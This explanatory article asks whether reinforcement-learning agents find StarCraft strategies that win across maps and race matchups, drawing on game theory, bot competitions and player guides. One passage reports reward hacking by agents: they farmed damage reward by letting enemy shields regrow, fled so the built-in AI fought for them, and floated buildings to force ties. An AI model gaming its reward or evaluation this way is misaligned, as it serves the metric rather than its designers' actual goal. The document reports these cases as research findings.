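# Do reinforcement-learning agents find StarCraft strategies that win on every map and in every matchup?

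## StarCraft, its agents and what a broken strategy is

StarCraft is a series of real-time strategy games by Blizzard Entertainment. In a standard match, two players build bases, raise armies and fight without taking turns. AI researchers work with two games in the series. The first is Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the original game, which programs have been able to play since 2009 through an interface called BWAPI. *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots, and Tournament Manager Software* (Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, 2018) describes the three yearly Brood War competitions for such programs. The second is StarCraft II, released in 2010. DeepMind and Blizzard built a research interface for it, which Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) presented in *StarCraft II*. The two games share three playable races and are played in broadly the same way, but their units, maps and engines differ,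 so a trick that wins in one may not exist in the other.

Programs that play StarCraft often win by exploits, meaning plans that rely on a specific flaw in the opponent, the map, the rules or the test set-up. The question is whether learning agents find any plan that keeps winning on every map and in every pairing of races, even against opponents who expect it.

### How a game works

Each player starts with one base and a few workers, usually at opposite ends of the map. The workers collect minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, an army, and technology that unlocks stronger units. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings or making the opponent give up. The deposits at a base run out, so both players must build new bases in a long game. The human games collected in *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) lasted about 11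 minutes on average.

A player who buys soldiers in the second minute has less money for workers. A rush is an early attack that gives up economic growth in this way to strike before the opponent is ready. If it fails, the rusher is usually behind for the rest of the game. Whether it fails depends a good deal on what the defender knows. A "fog of war" hides everything outside the sight of a player's own units, so players have to send scouts to find out what the opponent is building, and they try to mislead any enemy scouts they see.

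The three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, share no units. Terran players can lift many of their buildings off the ground and fly them away. Protoss units have shields that recharge after a fight. Zerg players can hatch many cheap fighters at once, such as the small, fast Zergling. A matchup is the pair of races in a game. Three of the six matchups are mirrors, with the same race on both sides, and the others are Terran against Protoss, Terran against Zerg and Protoss against Zerg. A build order, the planned sequence of buildings and units in the opening, belongs to one race, so it can be used in only three matchups. A strategy that wins in every matchup must therefore be either a family of openings, one per race, or something less tied to the opening, such as a way of handling units in battle.

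Maps differ in their ramps, bottlenecks and distances. Competitive players use a small pool of maps that changes from time to time. The games in Mathieu and colleagues' collection span one such change and cover ten maps. A setting is one map combined with one matchup, so ten maps and six matchups give sixty settings.

Blizzard also changes the rules through balance patches, so a claim that some rush is unbeatable needs to specify the game version. StarCraft II once gave each player six workers at the start and later gave twelve. According to PCGamesN's *Blizzard just dropped a game-changing Starcraft 2 update*, that change ended openings such as the 6-Pool, in which a Zerg player prepares Zerglings before adding a seventh worker. The 2026 update it covers, patch 5.0.16, cut the number to eight on Blizzard's public test server, and PCGamesN expected faster, more aggressive tactics to return.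 By 1 October 2026, a further patch on the test server had reversed most of the balance changes, as Kicevski (2026) reported in *Most of StarCraft II's 2026 Balance Overhaul Is Being Reversed*. Marczewski (2026) confirmed the reversal a day later in *Blizzard jednak się opamiętał i cofnął kontrowersyjną zmianę*.

Each player on Blizzard's online ladder has a matchmaking rating, or MMR, which rises with wins and falls with losses, much like the Elo rating in chess. Mathieu and colleagues give its range as roughly 0 to 7000, with the top 22% of players above 3500.

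### Scripted bots and learned agents

A scripted bot follows rules that a programmer wrote. StarCraft II comes with one, the built-in AI, which has ten difficulty levels. At the top three, it cheats by taking extra resources or seeing more of the map. Many papers measure their agents against it, but Vinyals and colleagues call its strategies "fairly narrow and thus easily exploitable". Many Brood War bots are scripts too, though some learn a little between games. ZZZKBot, which won two of the 2017 competitions, has four simple rushes from a single base and chooses among them based on its record against the current opponent.

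A learned agent gets its behaviour from data or practice, and usually stores it in the weights of a neural network. Hybrid agents combine learning with hand-written rules. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) describes an agent that learned its larger decisions and, in one version, used hand-written rules for fighting. That version tended to rush, which the paper attributes to its having only two basic kinds of soldier. An agent may therefore rush because of restrictions its makers imposed, rather than because it has discovered something about StarCraft.

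In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, $G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The natural reward in StarCraft is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. An agent makes thousands of choices before receiving it, each from up to $10^{26}$ possible actions in the version of the game that DeepMind's later agents played. None of the agents that Vinyals and colleagues trained on this reward alone developed a workable plan for the full game. Many researchers therefore add smaller rewards during the game for killing enemy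 units or gathering minerals, but an agent can collect these without winning.

Imitating human games gives the agent a better starting point. StarCraft II saves each game as a replay, a record from which the engine can reconstruct everything both players did, and researchers train a network on replays to predict the human player's next action. About 20 million replays are public, of which Mathieu and colleagues used some 1.4 million by players rated above 3500. After imitation alone, DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019), the best-known learned agent for the game, played better than 84% of active players, and further training took it above 99.8%. Imitation also means that the agent begins its search for new plans from human strategies. DeepMind deliberately kept AlphaStar's exploration close to those strategies throughout training, which helped it to learn at all but presumably made it less likely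 to find an opening that no human plays.

The agent learns by self-play, training against various versions of itself. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach back to a backgammon program of the 1990s. Its best-known problem is forgetting, which DeepMind explains with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock gives way to one that plays paper, then to scissors, then to rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but none is any stronger. A plan that easily beats the current training partner may therefore lose to other opponents. Training against a mixture of all past versions helps, but DeepMind found even that insufficient in StarCraft II and added exploiters, which are agents trained only to beat a given agent.

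### What an exploit can rest on

The simplest kind of exploit relies on a flaw in one particular opponent. Čertický and colleagues describe a human player who noticed that a bot would chase his Zergling whenever it came close. He ran the Zergling past the bot's army and led that army around the map until his own was ready. The trick works until the programmer programs the bot to ignore a lone Zergling, and there is no reason to expect it to work on a different bot.

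Other exploits depend on an imbalance in the map or between the races. If two starting bases are unusually close together, a rush arrives early, while the same build order on a larger map meets a finished defence. Organisers try to exclude such maps. AIIDE, the oldest Brood War competition, uses ten maps from expert human tournaments, chosen because they are known to be balanced for each race.

Superior control, the moment-to-moment handling of units that players call micro, can win even when the opponent's plan contains no mistake. A standard exercise sets three Stalkers, Protoss units that shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which fight hand to hand. The Stalkers lose if they fight at close range, but they can win by shooting, retreating when the Zealots get near, and shooting again. The agent in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) won almost every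 such fight after a short training. Programs have an obvious edge in control. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that human players take 30 to 300 actions a minute, with professionals often spiking above 500, while one of StarCraft II's interfaces lets a program give separate orders to every unit it can see without moving a camera. The limits that researchers set determine how much of a control advantage comes from the strategy and how much from the interface. DeepMind, for example, capped AlphaStar at 22 actions in any five seconds.

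Finally, an exploit can rest on the engine, the reward or the test set-up. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes two accounts from the makers of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small StarCraft II battles for training agents. The designers had rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields. Against Protoss, the agents learned to leave enemies alive, let the shields regrow and shoot them down again. In other early runs, the agents left the area in which the learning program controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle for them. Dharna and colleagues describe the shield trick as patched, but the 2021 paper reports it again in the same fight of Stalkers against Zealots. After the agent had learned to win, its reward rose sharply while its win rate fell and became unstable. In the work of Vinyals and colleagues,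 the most successful full-game agent exploited the test set-up. It avoided constant losses by lifting its Terran buildings out of reach until the 30-minute limit ended the game in a tie.

This sorting gives a first guess at where else a plan will work. A plan that exploits one bot should work only against that bot, and one that exploits a map only on that map. Good unit control might work wherever the same units appear, and an engine fault wherever the same engine runs. But plans often win for more than one of these reasons, and we can't tell which ones apply from a win alone.

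Few exploits are broken strategies. A broken strategy is a plan that, in a stated range of settings, leaves competent opponents with less than an even chance of winning, whichever known reply they use. The range matters because a plan can be broken on one map in one matchup but ordinary everywhere else.

### What "generalises" can mean

A strategy may generalise across maps, matchups, opponents or patches, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest. Mathieu and colleagues trained their agents on ten maps and with all three races. Their replays came from two balance patches, whose differences they judged small enough to ignore. That is reasonable for subtle adjustments but would not be for a change in the number of starting workers. The organisers of CIG, another Brood War competition, at first kept their maps secret so that bots would have to cope with unfamiliar ones. They stopped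 doing this in 2016 because they had found that entrants usually made no use of map knowledge.

Opponents are the hardest to define, since a new opponent might be a stronger version of the old one, an unrelated program, a human, or the same program after it has learned. At AIIDE in 2017, a bot called Iron led for most of the tournament. Iron did not learn between games, and two rivals that chose their strategies by past results overtook it near round 85 of 110, so Iron would have won if the tournament had ended before then.

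A small experiment shows that these tests can give different results. Opanowicz (2021), in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, first trained a Protoss agent on human replays and then let it practise against the built-in AI, which played Zerg at the Easy level, on a single map, Acropolis. The agent settled on a rush in which it built several basic Protoss barracks and about ten Zealots, and attacked in small waves as fast as possible. Opanowicz then ran 100 games against each race at each level, still on Acropolis.

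| Wins per 100 games, by the built-in AI's race | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 99 | 83 | 17 |
| Zerg | 96 | 47 | 24 |
| Protoss | 91 | 21 | 3 |

Against the Easy AI, the Protoss agent's rush worked well in all three matchups, although it had practised only against Zerg. Against the Medium AI, it still beat Terran soundly, with 83 wins, but was about even with Zerg and lost four games in five to Protoss. Opanowicz suspects that Terran suffered most because it has no melee units and the built-in AI handles its ranged units badly. If so, the 83 wins partly reflect a flaw in that AI rather than an advantage over Terran as a race. Against the Hard AI, the rush failed in every matchup, but it still won more games against Terran and Zerg than two more rounded agents that Opanowicz trained against a mix of Easy and Medium opponents. How the rush would do on another map is unknown.

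The Medium column averages 50 wins in 100, which describes only the games against Zerg. Averages also depend on which opponents are in the pool. In 2016 the CIG organisers split their competition into two stages, partly to stop top bots from climbing just by exploiting weak ones. They went back to a single stage a year later because the change seemed to have little effect on the final results, so weak opponents may distort rankings only slightly in practice.

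A strategy can have a high average win rate without being broken. An agent that wins every game in 57 of 60 settings and loses every game in the other three averages 95%, but an opponent who can steer the match into one of those three beats it every time. Write $p(\sigma, m, \rho)$ for the chance that strategy $\sigma$ wins in setting $m$ when the opponent answers with $\rho$. A win rate averages $p$ over whichever settings and opponents were tested. But $\sigma$ is broken across a range of settings only if $p$ stays above one half in every one of them and against every known reply by a competent opponent, so the lowest value of $p$ is what matters. Mathieu and colleagues partly address this by reporting, alongside an Elo rating, a "robustness" score that depends on the worst result against any single reference agent. The score misses any weakness that none of their six reference agents can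 exploit.

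## What game theory lets a strategy win

The maximum of that lowest value depends on the matchup. For a fixed setting $m$, we write $p(\sigma, m, \rho)$ as $p(s,t)$, the chance that strategy $s$ beats strategy $t$, counting a draw as half a win. A strategy here is a complete plan that includes the player's reactions to what the scouts find, so "look first, then choose" is a single strategy.

### Mirror matchups have a ceiling

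Both players in a mirror matchup have the same race and the same options. One starting position may be a little better than the other, but if the players draw positions at random, the advantage averages out, and

$$p(s,t) + p(t,s) = 1.$$

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) uses this equation to define a symmetric zero-sum game. Setting $t = s$ gives $p(s,s) = 1/2$. An opponent who copies $s$ therefore wins half the games, so the minimum of $p(s,t)$ over all replies $t$ is at most $1/2$. In Zerg against Zerg, no rush can beat every reply, because one of the replies is the same rush.

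The copying argument does not work between different races, since a Protoss player cannot build Zerglings. Such a matchup still has a value $v^*$, the win rate that one side can guarantee itself and the other side can hold it to:

$$v^* = \max_s \min_t p(s,t) = \min_t \max_s p(s,t).$$

Here $s$ and $t$ may be random mixtures of plans. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the standard solution for two-player zero-sum games. Suppose $v^*$ is 0.55 for Zerg against Protoss on some map. Then some Zerg strategy wins at least 55% of its games there whatever the Protoss player does, so that strategy is broken in that setting. In theory such an advantage can be any size, and only the people who choose the maps and write the balance patches limit it.

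An agent that has to play both races cannot average more than 50% against every opponent, because one possible opponent is a copy of itself. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) turns asymmetric games into symmetric ones by having each pair of strategies play twice, once from each side. The same can be done with races. Let $s$ be a family of openings with a plan for every race in every matchup. If two copies of $s$ play Zerg against Protoss and then swap races, each copy should win half the games overall. So if the Zerg plan in $s$ wins 55% of games against every Protoss reply, the Protoss plan in $s$ wins at most 45% against that Zerg plan.

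A strategy can therefore win every matchup only against a limited pool of opponents, who either don't know the best reply or can't carry it out. For example, a human may know exactly how a program's three Stalkers beat five Zealots but be too slow at unit control to do the same. The program's plan could then win more than half its games against humans in every matchup, including mirrors, but it would average only half against a second copy of the program.

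### Best responses and exploitability

The strategy $t$ that makes $p(s,t)$ lowest is the best response to $s$. The exploitability of $s$ is the distance from the value of the game down to its result against that best response:

$$\varepsilon(s) = v^* - \min_t p(s,t).$$

In a mirror matchup, $v^*$ is one half, so exploitability ranges from 0 to 0.5. It is 0 for a strategy that no opponent beats on average and 0.5 for one that some opponent beats every time.

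Ordinary match results can hide how exploitable an agent is. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a version of poker small enough to calculate the best response exactly. The agent lost 0.72 points a game against a near-optimal player. An opponent playing the best response to the agent would have won about 2.4 points a game, slightly more than the best response to a random player would win.

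Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard it is to find an opponent that beats a strategy. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since some opponent beats each of them every time. The strong program's weakness is harder to find, which matters in StarCraft because the game is too large for anyone to check every reply.

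*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies where no player gains by changing theirs alone. In a mirror matchup, a strategy with zero exploitability is one that both players could use in such an equilibrium. It guarantees only an even score, and a player who wants more has to rely on the opponent making mistakes. *Rock, Paper, StarCraft* (Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues, 2021) treated the choice among bots from the 2015 AIIDE competition as a game in itself, and its results suggest that a player does better by leaving the equilibrium when the opponent chooses badly. But leaving it usually makes the player exploitable.

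### Rush, expand, defend

In an invented example, each player in a mirror matchup picks one of three openings without seeing the other's choice: rush, expand (build a second base early) or defend (spend on early protection). Rush beats expand in 70% of games, expand beats defend in 60%, and defend beats rush in 65%. These results form a non-transitive cycle, so a player who always picks the same opening loses most games to an opponent who picks the opening that beats it.

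In equilibrium, the players mix the openings so that each one breaks even against the mix, because if one did better, everybody would switch to it. Let $r$, $e$ and $d$ be the shares of rush, expand and defend. Rush does 20 percentage points better than even against expand and 15 points worse against defend, so it breaks even when $0.20e = 0.15d$. Expand breaks even when $0.10d = 0.20r$. The shares add up to 1, so $r = 2/9$, $e = 3/9$ and $d = 4/9$.

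On a shorter map, the attackers would arrive before much of the defence was ready. Suppose rush then beats expand in 80% of games and defend beats rush in only 55%, while expand against defend stays the same. The conditions become $0.30e = 0.05d$ and $0.10d = 0.30r$, so the shares are 2/9 for rush, 1/9 for expand and 6/9 for defend. The rush is much stronger than before, yet good players use it exactly as often, because they expand less and defend more. How often strong players rush is therefore a poor guide to how strong the rush is.

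The table shortens the map further, with rush still beating expand in 80% of games on all but the ordinary map.

| Map | Defend beats rush | Equilibrium shares: rush, expand, defend | Exploitability of always rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 22%, 33%, 44% | 0.15 |
| Short | 55% | 22%, 11%, 67% | 0.05 |
| Shorter | 51% | 24%, 2%, 73% | 0.01 |
| Shortest | 45% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 |

Once defending wins less than half its games against rushing, rushing beats both alternatives, and the equilibrium is to rush every game. If defending wins between 40% and 50%, a player who knew the opponent would defend should still expand. Below 40%, rushing is the best choice whatever the opponent does. The equilibrium share of rushes jumps from about a quarter to all games after a small change in this win rate, although the exploitability of always rushing falls smoothly. An agent trained only on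 the shortest map would be right to rush every game there, but on the ordinary map it would lose 65% of its games to an opponent who defends.

The pool of opponents can also make a rush look better than it is. On the ordinary map, a rusher wins 52.5% of games when the pool has equal numbers of expanders and defenders. The same rush wins 66.5% when the pool has nine expanders for every defender. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes a similar problem with Elo ratings, which shift when someone adds near-copies of an existing agent to the pool.

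Elo ratings can mislead even when the players don't form a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues consider a player who narrowly beats two others, one of whom almost always beats the third. If the first player wins 55% of games against each of the others, and the second wins 95% against the third, then the first averages 55% and the second 70%, so Elo ranks the second highest. The first is more interesting to anyone looking for a broken strategy, because it is the only one of the three that wins more often than it loses against both others.

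### Why general exploits should be rare

Each race has three matchups, so a pool of seven maps gives it 21 settings. Suppose that an exploit has a 0.3 chance of working in each setting, where "working" means beating some fixed pool of opponents, and that success in one setting has no bearing on success in another. The chance that it works in all of them is

$$0.3^{21} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{-11},$$

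or about one in a hundred billion. Even an exploit with a 0.9 chance in each setting would work in all 21 only about 11% of the time.

If one shared cause decides all 21 settings, the chance that the exploit works in every one is 0.3. An engine fault that exists on every map and affects every race might be such a cause. The exploit works in an average of 6.3 settings in both cases, so the chances differ only because the successes cluster differently.

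Real exploits fall between these extremes. A rush that works on one short map probably works on another, so the figure that assumes independence is too pessimistic. An exploit that relies on a shared cause may still fail against one race or on one odd map. But the two figures are so far apart that almost any exploit that works everywhere should have a common cause. An opening that needs a short path, an undefended ramp and a slow opponent is a poor candidate for such an exploit.

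A few tests can help show which case applies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one exploit in ten depends on a shared cause and the other nine have an independent 30% chance of working in each setting. A single success doesn't help distinguish the two kinds, because both succeed 30% of the time. After successes in three settings, the chance of a shared cause is 55%, and after five it is 93%. This assumes the settings differ in ways that matter. Five wins on five short maps in one matchup would be little more evidence than one win.

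### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind hypothesized that the whole space of strategies in games that people like to play is shaped like a spinning top. A strategy's height in this shape represents its overall strength, and the width at each height represents how much strategies of about that strength beat one another in cycles. Under this hypothesis, the shape is narrow at the bottom, widest somewhere in the middle and narrow again at the top.

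Czarnecki and colleagues start from what keeps people playing a game. Practice has to improve results, which requires a strong overall ranking, and different styles have to counter one another, which requires cycles. They suppose that these counters matter less as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything.

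Part of the argument is a proof that very long cycles exist. Two players could spend the early game signalling an identity to each other through harmless moves, such as tiny turns of a unit. Each then looks up the two identities in a table that lists the winner, and the listed loser loses on purpose. With $n$ bits of signalling there are $2^n$ identities, and the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. At 60 actions a second for ten minutes, StarCraft allows at least 36,000 bits by the paper's estimate, and so a cycle of at least $2^{36000}$ strategies. Nobody would play these strategies, however, and the proof doesn't establish anything about cycles among serious ones.

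The evidence for the shape is experimental. The researchers used Nash clustering, which finds the equilibrium among all the strategies in a sample, groups the strategies used in that equilibrium as the top cluster, removes them, and repeats the process with the rest. In the invented example, the ordinary map gives a single cluster of three openings. The shortest map gives three clusters of one opening each, with rush at the top, then expand, then defend. A large cluster means there is a lot of cycling at that level.

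For small board games such as Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board, the researchers generated about 1,000 programs of varying strength per game, some of which tried to lose, and played every pair. The largest clusters were among programs of middling strength. In Blotto, a game in which each player divides troops among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as strength increased. The researchers then used these results to simulate training, starting with a small population of weak strategies and repeatedly replacing the oldest with the weakest one that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies without reaching the best one. Above a certain size, which depended on the game, almost all populations reached it.

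If StarCraft has this shape, exploits should be common among middling players and agents, and most should work only against particular opponents. Plans near the top should have fewer counters, so a plan that wins there is more likely to win generally. Cycles can remain even at the top, since the strongest cluster contained more than one strategy even on the 3×3 Go board. The ordering also applies to whole clusters, so a strong agent can still lose to a particular opponent from a lower cluster, even one that is weak against everybody else.

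The evidence for StarCraft is weaker than for the other games. Czarnecki and colleagues analyzed the results of 900 agents from AlphaStar's training and found a similar shape. But they warn that this is the geometry AlphaStar's training produced, which may differ from that of StarCraft II itself. Training kept adding agents that could beat the earlier ones, and the earliest agents never learned to defend against the later ones. The earliest agents therefore look like strategies that lose to everything, though none of them tried to lose. The researchers would expect a cone instead of a spinning top if weak strategies were sampled more fairly. The sample also includes only strategies that this one training process found, so it is a poor guide to how many counters remain at the highest possible level of play.

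Referees for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS also had doubts about *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020). In the published reviews, one argued that almost any game with a sequence of moves would have the long cycles, and asked whether a table of random results would produce the same bulge. An appendix does show a bulge in random tables, provided that each strategy also has a strength of its own, so the bulge may reflect little more than the fact that most strategies are mediocre. The referee still wanted tests on random games with many moves. Another thought the fitted curve matched the AlphaStar data poorly.

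*JiangJun* (2023), which describes a program for Chinese chess, applied the same clustering to over 10,000 human games and also found the most cycling at middling ratings. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) analyzed professional StarCraft II results with a model that does not assume a single ranking of players. Under a single ranking, every player should do worse against a stronger opponent than against a weaker one. In the version of the model that predicted results best, more than 70% of trios broke this rule. A trio can break the rule without forming a cycle, as in the example above, where one player beats both others 55% of the time even though one of them is stronger than the other.

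Bertrand and colleagues looked for cycles more directly. Their model gives each player $i$ two numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(u_i v_j - v_i u_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If every $v_i$ is positive, the players form a ranking by $u_i/v_i$. If the points $(u_i, v_i)$ surround the origin, they form a cycle. Any table of results is a sum of such patterns, at most one of which is a ranking, so the largest pattern shows which kind of structure dominates. For the AlphaStar agents, it was a ranking.

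Bertrand and colleagues then compared 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games with 4.7 million online chess games between strong players. The chess results fit a ranking cleanly once they kept only pairs of players with more than 80 games against each other. The StarCraft II results also leaned towards a ranking, but less cleanly than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games. But they pooled the games regardless of race, so a player who is bad against Zerg could produce some of the same irregularities as a clash of styles.

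## How maps and races confine a strategy

StarCraft players who write up a strategy usually note where it stops working. According to *Help:Strategy*, the author guide for the player-maintained encyclopedia Liquipedia, every strategy article should have a section on counters and another on notable maps. The limits depend on the map's shape and on what the opposing race can build in the first few minutes.

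### Distance, ramps and second bases

The defender can keep building while the attacking army walks between the bases. If the army leaves at 5:00 and walks for 30 seconds, the defender can use everything finished by 5:30. The attacker's reinforcements must then walk the same path, while the defender's new units appear beside the fight. A longer path delays both the army and its reinforcements, so a rush that depends on being a few units ahead may have lost its lead by the time it arrives.

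Ramps and other narrow passages, which players call chokes, limit how many attackers can fight at once. A defender can also block a ramp with buildings and shoot from behind them. Terrain can also help an attacker, as in a cannon rush, where a Protoss player builds Photon Cannons (fixed guns) close enough to hit the enemy base. *Immortal Busts*, a collection of tricks on a players' forum, shows the best-known places to build these cannons on five StarCraft II maps. The places differ from map to map, so a player has to learn new ones for each map.

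The land around the second base can change the opponent's opening. Liquipedia's *2 Rax Academy (vs. Zerg)* describes a Brood War build in which the Terran player appears to prepare an early attack. The Zerg player responds by building too many Sunken Colonies, which are defensive buildings, and the Terran player expands instead of attacking. Liquipedia rates the build as strong on Destination and Raid Assault, where Zerg players usually open with two hatcheries (their main buildings), and weaker on Arcadia and Loki, where they usually open with three. The Terran player can follow the same steps on all four maps, but the bluff works best against the two-hatchery opening.

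Flying units don't need ramps, but their routes still depend on the map. *Immortal Busts* describes a Protoss plan that uses flying Oracles and Tempests, and suggests it for maps where these units can harass both the Terran player's workers and the ramp.

On a map with two starting positions, each player knows where the other starts, but on a map with four, a rusher has three places to look. A scout sent to one of them at random misses the enemy two times in three. The defender has the same problem and may discover the rush too late.

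### What each race can answer

Terran soldiers can shoot from inside a bunker, Protoss players can build cannons, and Zerg players in Brood War can build Sunken Colonies. A rush has to arrive before these defences are ready, so the best moment to attack depends on the opponent's race and often on their build. Liquipedia's *Protoss Early Timing Windows (vs. Zerg)* describes periods when the only fighting units a Zerg player following one build can produce are Zerglings. A Protoss player who has practised attacking in those periods can't use the same timing against Terran.

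Races also differ in how they detect invisible units. Protoss Dark Templar are invisible, and an opponent without a detector can't shoot them. Zerg players start Brood War with a detector, the Overlord, but Terran and Protoss players have to build one. UAlbertaBot, which plays a random race, tried a Dark Templar rush 201 times at the 2023 AIIDE competition. Jay Scott, who writes the rival bot Steamhammer, reports in a series of posts, *AIIDE 2023* (2023), that the rush won 20 of 73 games against Dragon, the only Terran bot, and 4 of 128 against three Protoss bots and one Zerg bot. A programmer can fix this weakness with a single rule. Locutus, a Protoss bot, builds a mobile detector once it sees that the enemy can make invisible units, according to its author's statement, reproduced in *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results* (Churchill and Kelly, 2019).

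Some units also do badly against particular enemy units at any point in the game. The Roach, a tough Zerg ground unit in StarCraft II, loses to the Terran Marauder and the Protoss Immortal, so a Roach rush has to win before the opponent has many of either.

### Seven Roaches on two maps

In 2010, a player using the name Lomilar wrote EvolutionChamber, a program that searches for Zerg build orders in StarCraft II. *Using genetic algorithms to find Starcraft 2 build orders* (Brandy, 2010) explains how it works. The user chooses a target, such as seven Roaches. The program then simulates a population of build orders, each a list of actions. It skips actions that the rules forbid and waits when there isn't enough money for the next one. A build scores well if it comes close to the target and gets there quickly. The program copies the best builds with random insertions and deletions, and repeats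 the process. It keeps several populations apart and replaces any that stop improving.

The simulation contains no opponent and no map. PC Gamer's *Computer program finds devastating Starcraft 2 build orders* points out that it also leaves out the time workers need to travel between building sites. Under these conditions, the program found a build that has seven Roaches ready at 4:45, almost 45 seconds sooner than a well-known rush with five Roaches.

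Part of the gain came from buying an Overlord early, which most players would have thought wasteful. The program buys one Overlord just before it starts the building that unlocks Roaches and another just after, although it won't need the second one's extra army supply until later. In Brandy's analysis, the program gives up almost nothing by buying the second Overlord early. Zerg units hatch from larvae, and a hatchery stops growing new larvae when three are waiting. Larvae pile up while the program waits for the building, so using one for the Overlord makes room for another that would not have grown otherwise.

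This saving is the same on every map and against every race because it concerns only the Zerg player's economy, but the chance of winning varies. Brandy reports that one player called an all-in version of the rush, in which the workers join the attack, unstoppable in one matchup. PC Gamer described the rush as especially effective against Protoss.

Liquipedia's *7 Roach Rush / Expand / Lair* gives Desert Oasis as an example of a map whose long path counts against the build. To illustrate with invented times, seven Roaches might reach the enemy 35 seconds after hatching on a short two-player map, but need a minute on Desert Oasis.

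A Terran opponent can counter the build well on both maps. It makes no early Zerglings, so a Terran worker can scout without being chased away. On a question site for players, Wijsman recommends building a bunker and three barracks and using most of the resources for Marauders. On Desert Oasis, the barracks have 25 more seconds to produce them.

The map should matter more against Protoss. Stalkers can shoot at Roaches, retreat and shoot again, but only while they have room to retreat, as players noted in the forum thread *7rr zvp macro transition* (2010). A longer path gives them more room. On the short map, a Protoss player may have to rely on a wall at the ramp, with cannons and spell-casting Sentries behind it. Wijsman cites a recorded game in which this defense stopped even the all-in version of the rush. The rush probably has its best chance on the short map against a Protoss player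 who hasn't scouted and has no wall.

Against Zerg, the natural reply is to build Roaches too, because Wijsman thinks Zerglings and Banelings (which explode on contact) can't stop the attack. A defender who copies the build exactly has seven Roaches at the same time as the attacker, and they don't have to cross the map. The rush can still beat a Zerg player who puts economy ahead of defense early on, but it can't win more often than it loses against the same build on either map.

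The evidence for these results is mostly players' recollections, which conflict. In *The 3 Roach Rush (lightning Ragnarok Majesty)*, a forum thread about a smaller, three-Roach rush, one player wrote that Roach rushes might kill Protoss players but that Terran players defended easily. Another player later wrote that the three-Roach rush was amazing against Terran but hopeless against Protoss cannons. A third replied that Terran bunkers were quicker to build than cannons.

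Liquipedia now lists the seven-Roach build for every matchup, but with a more modest aim. The player uses the Roaches to threaten the opponent while expanding, and retreats if they meet too many Marauders or Immortals. A plan that only has to gain time or do a little damage can survive counters that would defeat an all-in attack, so it can be useful in more settings without being overpowered in any of them.

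### Patches and new maps

A patch can end a strategy even if nobody finds a counter. The seven-Roach build includes an unusual step when the player has 10 workers. A game that starts with 12 workers is already past that point, so nobody can play the build in its original form. Liquipedia's *7 Gate Blink +2 (vs. Zerg)* describes another outdated strategy, an attack with teleporting Stalkers, under a notice that it belongs to a previous expansion of StarCraft II.

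Brood War bots don't have to adapt to new patches. The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition's *Tournament Rules* (2025) allow only version 1.16.1 of the game, so an exploit can keep working until rivals counter it. The organisers can still change the maps. In 2023, according to Scott, five of the ten maps had appeared in earlier AIIDE competitions, and the other five were chosen at random from a large pool.

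The new maps made little difference to the top two bots. BananaBrain, which won, had an average win rate of 85% on the familiar maps and 84% on the new ones. Stardust, which came second, averaged 82% and 85%. Apparently neither relied much on memorising good places to attack, since new maps should hurt a bot that does. This fits with the CIG organisers' decision to give up secret maps because entrants made so little use of known ones.

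Preparing a bot for particular maps can also go wrong. Monster and Stardust met in the final of the 2020–21 Student StarCraft AI Tournament, another Brood War competition. A mix-up in the code for the maps probably kept the bots from playing at full strength, according to the announcement of a rematch, *ai showmatch monster vs stardust*.

### One pair of bots on ten maps

The 2023 AIIDE competition shows how much the map can matter even when the bots, races and rules stay the same. Nine scripted bots played 290 rounds, so each pair met about 29 times on each map. BananaBrain, Stardust and PurpleWave all play Protoss, so they met in mirror matchups. Scott's tables list BananaBrain's win rates against the other two.

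| Map | BananaBrain against Stardust | BananaBrain against PurpleWave |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | 86% | 62% |
| Match Point | 31% | 45% |
| Polaris Rhapsody | 14% | 62% |
| Longinus | 45% | 69% |
| Neo Sylphid | 52% | 62% |
| Arcadia II | 69% | 57% |
| Colosseum II | 17% | 66% |
| Empire of the Sun | 72% | 52% |
| Neo Ground Zero | 48% | 55% |
| Roadkill | 45% | 48% |
| All maps | 48% | 58% |

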